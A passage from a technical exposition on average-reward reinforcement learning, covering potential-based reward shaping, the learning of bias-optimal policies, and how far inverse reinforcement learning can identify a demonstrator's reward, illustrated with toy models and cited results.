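A good potential can still save time for algorithms that change their values a little at each step. With the rough guess, the van's learner starts within 1 of the correct value in every state, instead of having to build up differences of 9 by passing value back from the sale over many trips. Shaping can also improve exploration. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which shaping reduces how far ahead a learner effectively has to plan, or how many states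 it has to search.

If the potential Φ is too high in some state, the agent keeps going there until experience has lowered the state's estimated value, but if Φ is too low, an agent that rarely explores may stay away and so gather no experience that could correct the error.

It is also hard to measure how much a potential has helped by this standard. Zurek and Chen cite results showing that a learner cannot in general estimate the span, even to within a constant factor, from a number of samples polynomial in S, A and the span.

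### Learning which gain-optimal policy is best

The methods above aim to maximize gain. Mahadevan's survey found that none of the average-reward algorithms it covered could reliably distinguish bias-optimal policies from other gain-optimal ones.

The two-loop example, in which only the loop through w is bias-optimal, shows why. In the correct table, both choices at s have the value 0, because the higher value of u makes up for the later reward. An algorithm that learns this table exactly has no basis for preferring either loop, and one that learns it approximately chooses whichever loop its estimation errors favor. Potential-based shaping does not break the tie, because it subtracts the same Φ(s) from both values.

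A second equation is needed to choose among policies with the same gain. In a follow-up paper, *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies*, Mahadevan proposed a method that learns a model of the environment and uses nested optimality equations. In a test on admitting customers to a queue, the method used the queue much more efficiently than one that maximised only gain.

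Solving nested equations with estimated quantities creates a new difficulty, which Boone and Tuynman illustrate with a model that has one unknown number, θ. One policy has a gain of 2 and collects an additional early reward, while the other has a gain of 2 + θ and no such reward. If θ is exactly 0, the policies tie on gain and the first is bias-optimal. But an estimate of θ will almost never be exactly 0, so an algorithm that treats its estimate as the truth will choose the second policy whenever the estimate is positive, however much data it has.

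Their algorithm HOPE therefore treats actions as tied if they differ by less than a tolerance of t^(−1/4) after t steps. Errors in estimated averages shrink faster, roughly like t^(−1/2). After 10,000 steps the tolerance is 0.1 and the typical error is on the order of 0.01, so the algorithm recognises true ties. The tolerance also tends to zero, so the algorithm eventually detects every true difference. For instance, a difference of 0.05 exceeds the tolerance after 160,000 steps. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero for gain, for bias and for every higher order, including Blackwell optimality. This addresses Mahadevan's finding for communicating models, at least in the limit.

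However, the algorithm may never be able to certify its answer, because stopping in finite time requires a unique Bellman-optimal policy. In the example with θ = 0, no finite sample can rule out a tiny positive θ, so the algorithm must keep sampling even after it has found the right policy.

Shaping cannot remove this obstacle to identifying a gain-optimal policy. A learner that knows Φ could subtract the added terms and recover the original problem, so if stopping were possible with shaping, it would also be possible without it. In stay-or-move, a potential of 10 at y reduces the deterministic Bellman-optimal policies from three to two. It rules out staying everywhere but leaves both policies that move once and then stay.

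## What behaviour reveals about the reward under each criterion

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent, called the demonstrator, and tries to infer its reward. The observer cannot detect reward changes that leave the demonstrator's behaviour the same, and so can infer the reward only up to such changes. This limit matters little if the observer only wants to imitate the demonstrator, but, as Skalse and Abate stress, it matters a great deal if the observer wants to know what the demonstrator is trying to achieve.

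The observer also has to assume something about how the demonstrator chooses its policy. Here, a reward is compatible with a policy if a demonstrator of the assumed kind could have chosen that policy under it. The sets below assume the observer knows the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's whole policy. In practice, an observer estimates a policy by counting actions, which requires many visits to each state. For transient states, this means watching many separate runs.

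### Gain-optimal demonstrators

Suppose the model is unichain. A reward r is compatible with a gain-optimal demonstrator if and only if there are a number g and a function h with

g + h(s) ≥ r(s,a) + E h(s') for every pair (s,a),

and equality on the pairs that the demonstrator uses recurrently.

These conditions follow from the earlier slack test, by which a policy is gain-optimal exactly when its slack is zero in all its recurrent states. The conditions also apply in communicating models.

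Equality is required only on recurrent state-action pairs. In a unichain model, two demonstrators that behave alike in their recurrent states are therefore compatible with the same rewards, whatever they do elsewhere. Their actions in transient states give no information about the rewards there, because those rewards have zero weight in the average.

A van driver always does local work at the depot, for a reward of 2. The observer knows that a sale in town gives 7 and that setting out and trying for the town give 0. If the observer puts the van on the road, the driver sells at the roadside. This choice is compatible with any roadside price up to 4, even −1,000, because the driver then returns to the depot and earns 2 per step forever. It therefore does not show that the roadside price is good. Prices above 4 are incompatible only because repeated trips to the roadside would then beat local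 work.

In the stay-or-move example, suppose staying gives reward p at x and q at y, and moving gives m from x and n from y. If the demonstrator moves from x and stays at y, the compatible rewards are those with p ≤ q and m + n ≤ 2q. The observer learns that neither staying at x nor cycling between the two states has a higher average reward than staying at y, but m could still be −1,000,000.

If the demonstrator stays everywhere, p must equal q, and again m + n ≤ 2q. Here the choice at x reveals something about the reward, because the model is not unichain and the choice determines where the agent settles.

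### Bias-optimal demonstrators

A bias-optimal demonstrator also cares about what it collects on the way. Its compatible rewards satisfy the same inequality, but equality must now hold for every action it takes, including those in transient states. A second condition deals with the remaining ties. There must be a function k with

k(s) ≥ −h(s) + E k(s')

for every action that attains equality in the first condition, with equality on the pairs that the demonstrator uses recurrently. This is the gain test again, with −h as the reward.

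To see that the two conditions are sufficient, average the second one under the demonstrator's policy π. This gives P*_π h = 0, so h is the demonstrator's own bias. For any other gain-optimal policy σ, summing the slack along its path gives

h − h_σ = P*_σ h + (expected total slack).

The slack is nonnegative, and averaging the second condition under σ gives P*_σ h ≥ 0, so σ's bias is no higher than the demonstrator's. The conditions are also necessary, because a bias-optimal policy passes both stages of the two-stage computation described earlier.

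The observer can now learn about the roadside price from the van driver's choice to sell there. From the road, selling gives the roadside price and then local work, so its total relative to the gain is the price minus 2. Trying for the town takes two attempts on average and one more step for the sale, so its total is 7 − 3 × 2 = 1. Since the driver sells at the roadside, the price must be at least 3. It still cannot exceed 4, so it lies between 3 and 4.

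The next table shows what an observer of stay-or-move can conclude about the two rewards for moving, given that staying gives a reward of 1 in both states.

| Observed policy | If gain-optimal | If bias-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Stay everywhere | m + n ≤ 2 | m ≤ 1 and n ≤ 1 |
| Move from x, stay at y | m + n ≤ 2 | m ≥ 1 and m + n ≤ 2 |

Undiscounted shaping with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 10 changes the original values m = n = 0 to m = 10 and n = −10. Both the original and shaped rewards explain why a gain-optimal demonstrator would stay in every state. Only the original reward explains this behaviour in a bias-optimal demonstrator, because under the shaped reward it would move from x to y to collect the 10. An observer who simplifies an inferred reward by adding a potential difference may therefore turn a correct explanation into a false one.

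Many rewards are compatible with the behaviour of either kind of demonstrator. Multiplying a compatible reward by a positive number gives another, and a constant reward is compatible with every policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention the constant reward as a pathological case of the same problem under discounting.

### Demonstrators with an entropy bonus

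Many methods assume that the demonstrator maximises the long-run average of r(s,a) − τ log π(a|s), where the temperature τ is positive. The second term averages to τ times the entropy of the action choice, so it rewards spreading probability over several actions. Good actions are then more likely than bad ones, but every action has positive probability.

To find this policy, let c(a) = r(s,a) + E h(s') and let w(a) be the probability of action a in state s. The average optimality equation becomes

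g + h(s) = max over w of Σ w(a)[c(a) − τ log w(a)].

Write Z for the sum of exp(c(a)/τ) over all actions, and π(a|s) for exp(c(a)/τ)/Z. The expression to maximise then equals

τ log Z − τ Σ w(a) log[w(a)/π(a|s)].

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between w and π, which is never negative and is zero only if w = π. The best choice is therefore π, and g + h(s) = τ log Z. Taking the logarithm of π(a|s) and rearranging gives

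r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + g + h(s) − E h(s').

The observer knows the first term. The remaining terms are a constant and a potential difference with Φ = −h, so behaviour determines the reward up to an additive constant and a potential difference.

Every choice of g and h also gives a compatible reward. Substituting the formula into the optimality equation shows that g and h solve it, and that π is the corresponding policy. It remains to rule out a second solution g', h' with a different policy. The difference u = h' − h would satisfy

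exp[(g' − g + u(s))/τ] = Σ π(a|s) exp[E u(s')/τ].

At a state where u is largest, this gives g' ≤ g, and where u is smallest, it gives g' ≥ g, so g' = g. Every action from a state where u is largest must then lead only to states where u is also largest, and the same holds for the smallest value. If the largest and smallest values differed, there would be two separate sets of states that no action could leave. A unichain or communicating model cannot have two such sets, so u is constant and the policy is the same.

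In stay-or-move with the original rewards and τ = 1, the demonstrator stays with probability e/(1+e), or about 73%, in both states. The observer can infer from the formula that staying gives the same reward in both states, and that a round trip of two moves gives 2 less than staying for two steps. If staying gives 1, then m + n = 0. The observer could infer only that m + n ≤ 2 from a gain-optimal demonstrator that stayed everywhere.

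The original rewards and the shaped ones, with m = 10 and n = −10, both satisfy m + n = 0, so we cannot tell them apart from this demonstrator's behaviour. The temperature does fix the scale, because doubling every reward would raise the probability of staying to about 88%.

The formula also covers transient states if the demonstrator follows the same rule there, which the long-run average alone does not require. In the earlier example, where the choice in state 1 is between rewards of 100 and 1, a demonstrator with τ = 50 picks the larger reward about 88% of the time. The observer can compute the difference between the rewards as 50 × log(0.879/0.121), or about 99. A gain-optimal demonstrator would reveal nothing about either reward.

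This information comes from the demonstrator's mistakes, so an observer learns it slowly when the demonstrator is nearly perfect. At τ = 0.1, for example, the agent in stay-or-move moves only about once in 22,000 steps.

### Learning a reward from average-reward behaviour

Wu, Ke and Wu (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, turn this model of behaviour into a learning algorithm that needs no discount factor. They assume that every policy produces an ergodic process with a single long-run distribution, in which every state has probability above some positive minimum. This rules out transient states and also stay-or-move, where staying everywhere produces two recurrent classes.

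The method describes each state-action pair by numerical features. Among all policies whose long-run average features match the demonstrator's, it looks for the one with the highest entropy. When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints, so the method can search for the policy by searching for the reward weights.

Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

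1. It estimates how good each action is for the learner under the current reward.
2. It shifts the learner's policy towards the better actions, while keeping some randomness.
3. It raises the reward for features that the demonstrator shows more often than the learner, and lowers it for those that the learner shows more often.

The algorithm saves computation by changing the reward again before it has completely solved the learner's problem. Wu and colleagues prove that it needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to come within ε of a stationary point, apart from an error that depends on how accurately it estimates action values. The proof assumes that repeated value estimates contract in span, because the usual contraction argument fails without discounting.

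At a stationary point, the update rule leaves the reward unchanged. That reward need not be the demonstrator's own, since adding a constant or a potential difference to it would produce the same behaviour.

They tested the method on five simulated robots and compared it with two earlier methods, IQ-Learn and f-IRL. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Robot | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | Wu and colleagues | Demonstrator |
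|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,909 | 3,083 | 3,564 | 4,115 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,132 | 11,259 | 12,634 | 15,467 |
| Walker | 5,155 | 5,378 | 5,423 | 5,323 |
| Ant | 3,486 | 5,460 | 4,053 | 5,783 |
| Humanoid | 661 | 3,580 | 7,379 | 7,137 |

The new method scored highest on every robot except the ant. The humanoid comparison with IQ-Learn is weak because Wu and colleagues could not reproduce the competitive score that IQ-Learn's developers reported. These scores measure how well the learner performs the task, and a learner can perform well with a reward quite unlike the demonstrator's.

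A separate test compared the learned rewards with the true ones on a pendulum and a simulated lunar lander. The new method had a smaller error than IQ-Learn on both. Error was measured by the span, which ignores a constant added to the reward but counts a difference in shaping potential. Average-reward behaviour does not determine that potential, so a low error may depend partly on which rewards the learner's network tends to produce.

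Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extend the approach to large populations in which each agent responds to the distribution of all the others. They too assume ergodicity under every policy. To recover a contraction, they subtract a part common to all the transition probabilities. The remaining probabilities sum to less than one, which has an effect similar to discounting. In simulations of spreading malware and of consumer choice, the learned policies closely matched the demonstrators'.

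### Two discount factors

The discounted version of the entropy formula is the first theorem of Cao and colleagues. For a known discount factor γ, the compatible rewards are

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE v(s'),

where v can be any function of the state. With N states, this leaves N free numbers, as many as in the average-reward case. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who established it in 2002 for econometric models of repeated choice.

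Cao and colleagues then show how a second demonstrator can remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose two agents have the same reward and temperature but different known discount factors, γ1 and γ2. If two rewards both explain both agents, their difference F must satisfy

F(s,a) = v1(s) − γ1E v1(s') = v2(s) − γ2E v2(s')

for some functions v1 and v2. If this is possible only when v1 or v2 is constant, then F is constant too, and the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of problems "value-distinguishing".

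Stay-or-move meets the condition for any two discount factors, because its discounted classes share only constants. Let τ = 1, and let the true reward be 1 for staying and 0 for moving. At γ = 0.9, another compatible reward gives 1 for staying and 0.9 for moving at x, and 0.9 for staying and −1 for moving at y. An agent with γ = 0.9 moves from x 27% of the time under both rewards. An agent with γ = 0.5 also moves from x 27% of the time under the true reward, but would do so 38% of the time under the other, so observing this second agent rules out the other reward.

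The discount factors also need to be far enough apart. Repeating the exercise with 0.99 and 0.999 instead of 0.9 and 0.5 gives predictions that differ by only about a third of a percentage point, so the observer would need a very precise estimate of the second policy to tell the rewards apart. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that small errors in estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward when the equations are close to having extra solutions.

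In some models, an observer cannot fully determine the reward from behaviour, however many discount factors are used. In the example with two loops, every policy alternates between s and one of the other two states. If the agent gets a bonus of 5 for leaving s, whichever loop it chooses, every policy receives the bonus at the same times. The bonus therefore affects no choice at any discount factor, and the observer can never detect it.

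The same argument works with one discounted demonstrator and one average-reward demonstrator. Two rewards that explain both demonstrators' behaviour must differ by a change that belongs to both classes. In stay-or-move and the van model, the classes share only constants, so this pair of demonstrators also determines the reward up to a constant.

### Other ways to narrow the set

An average-reward demonstrator has no discount factor to vary, but the observer can watch it after the transitions change. Suppose that in stay-or-move an attempt to move from x begins to fail half the time, while r(s,a) stays the same. If two rewards are both consistent with the behaviour before and after the change, let Δ1 and Δ2 be the values of Φ(y) − Φ(x) before and after it. The amount added for staying is the same constant in both cases. The amounts added for moving must also match, so Δ1 = Δ2/2 at x and Δ1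 = Δ2 at y. Both differences are therefore zero, and only the constant remains unknown.

The ambiguity can matter to an observer who wants to predict behaviour after the same change. Before the change, the reward with m = n = 0 and the reward with m = 10 and n = −10 give the same gains. Afterwards, the second reward makes cycling attractive. A round trip takes an average of two attempts, which earn 20 in total, and one move back, which earns −10. It therefore earns 10 in three steps, compared with 3 for staying. An observer who had settled on the second reward would predict the wrong behaviour for a gain-optimal agent.

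A deadline can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour over a finite horizon can determine a time-independent reward up to a constant if the observer knows the terminal reward. In stay-or-move, two steps are enough. On the last step, the agent considers only immediate rewards, so its choices show how moving compares with staying in each state. Its choice at x on the first step then shows how much better it is to be at y than at x with one step left.

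*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the ambiguity returns when the reward may differ at each step of a finite, undiscounted task. The behaviour of an entropy-regularised demonstrator then determines the rewards only up to potential differences, which may also vary from step to step, and changes to the reward in situations that never occur.

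Another option is to require that the reward depend only on the state. Two compatible average-reward explanations can then differ by a potential Φ only if, in each state, every action gives the same E Φ(s'). In stay-or-move, the agent at x can choose either state as the next, so Φ must be constant, and a single entropy-regularised demonstrator determines the reward up to a constant. In the model with two loops, u and w must have the same potential, but that of s can differ. Cao and colleagues give the corresponding condition for discounted reward. In deterministic models, their condition requires that a chain connect all the states, with each consecutive pair reachable in one step from a common state.

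When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, an average-reward demonstrator's behaviour determines the weights if no nonzero combination of the features equals a constant plus a potential difference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a finite-horizon counterpart, in which the directions that the observer cannot identify are the same for all weights. In the other directions, the squared error falls as 1/n in the number of demonstrations n.

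Two other recent methods, both for discounted reward, choose one of the compatible rewards by convention. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, select a reward by least squares, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator uses it. They describe it as a representative of the compatible set and do not claim that it is the demonstrator's true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that shaping leaves the fit to the data unchanged, then imposes a normalisation that only one reward satisfies.
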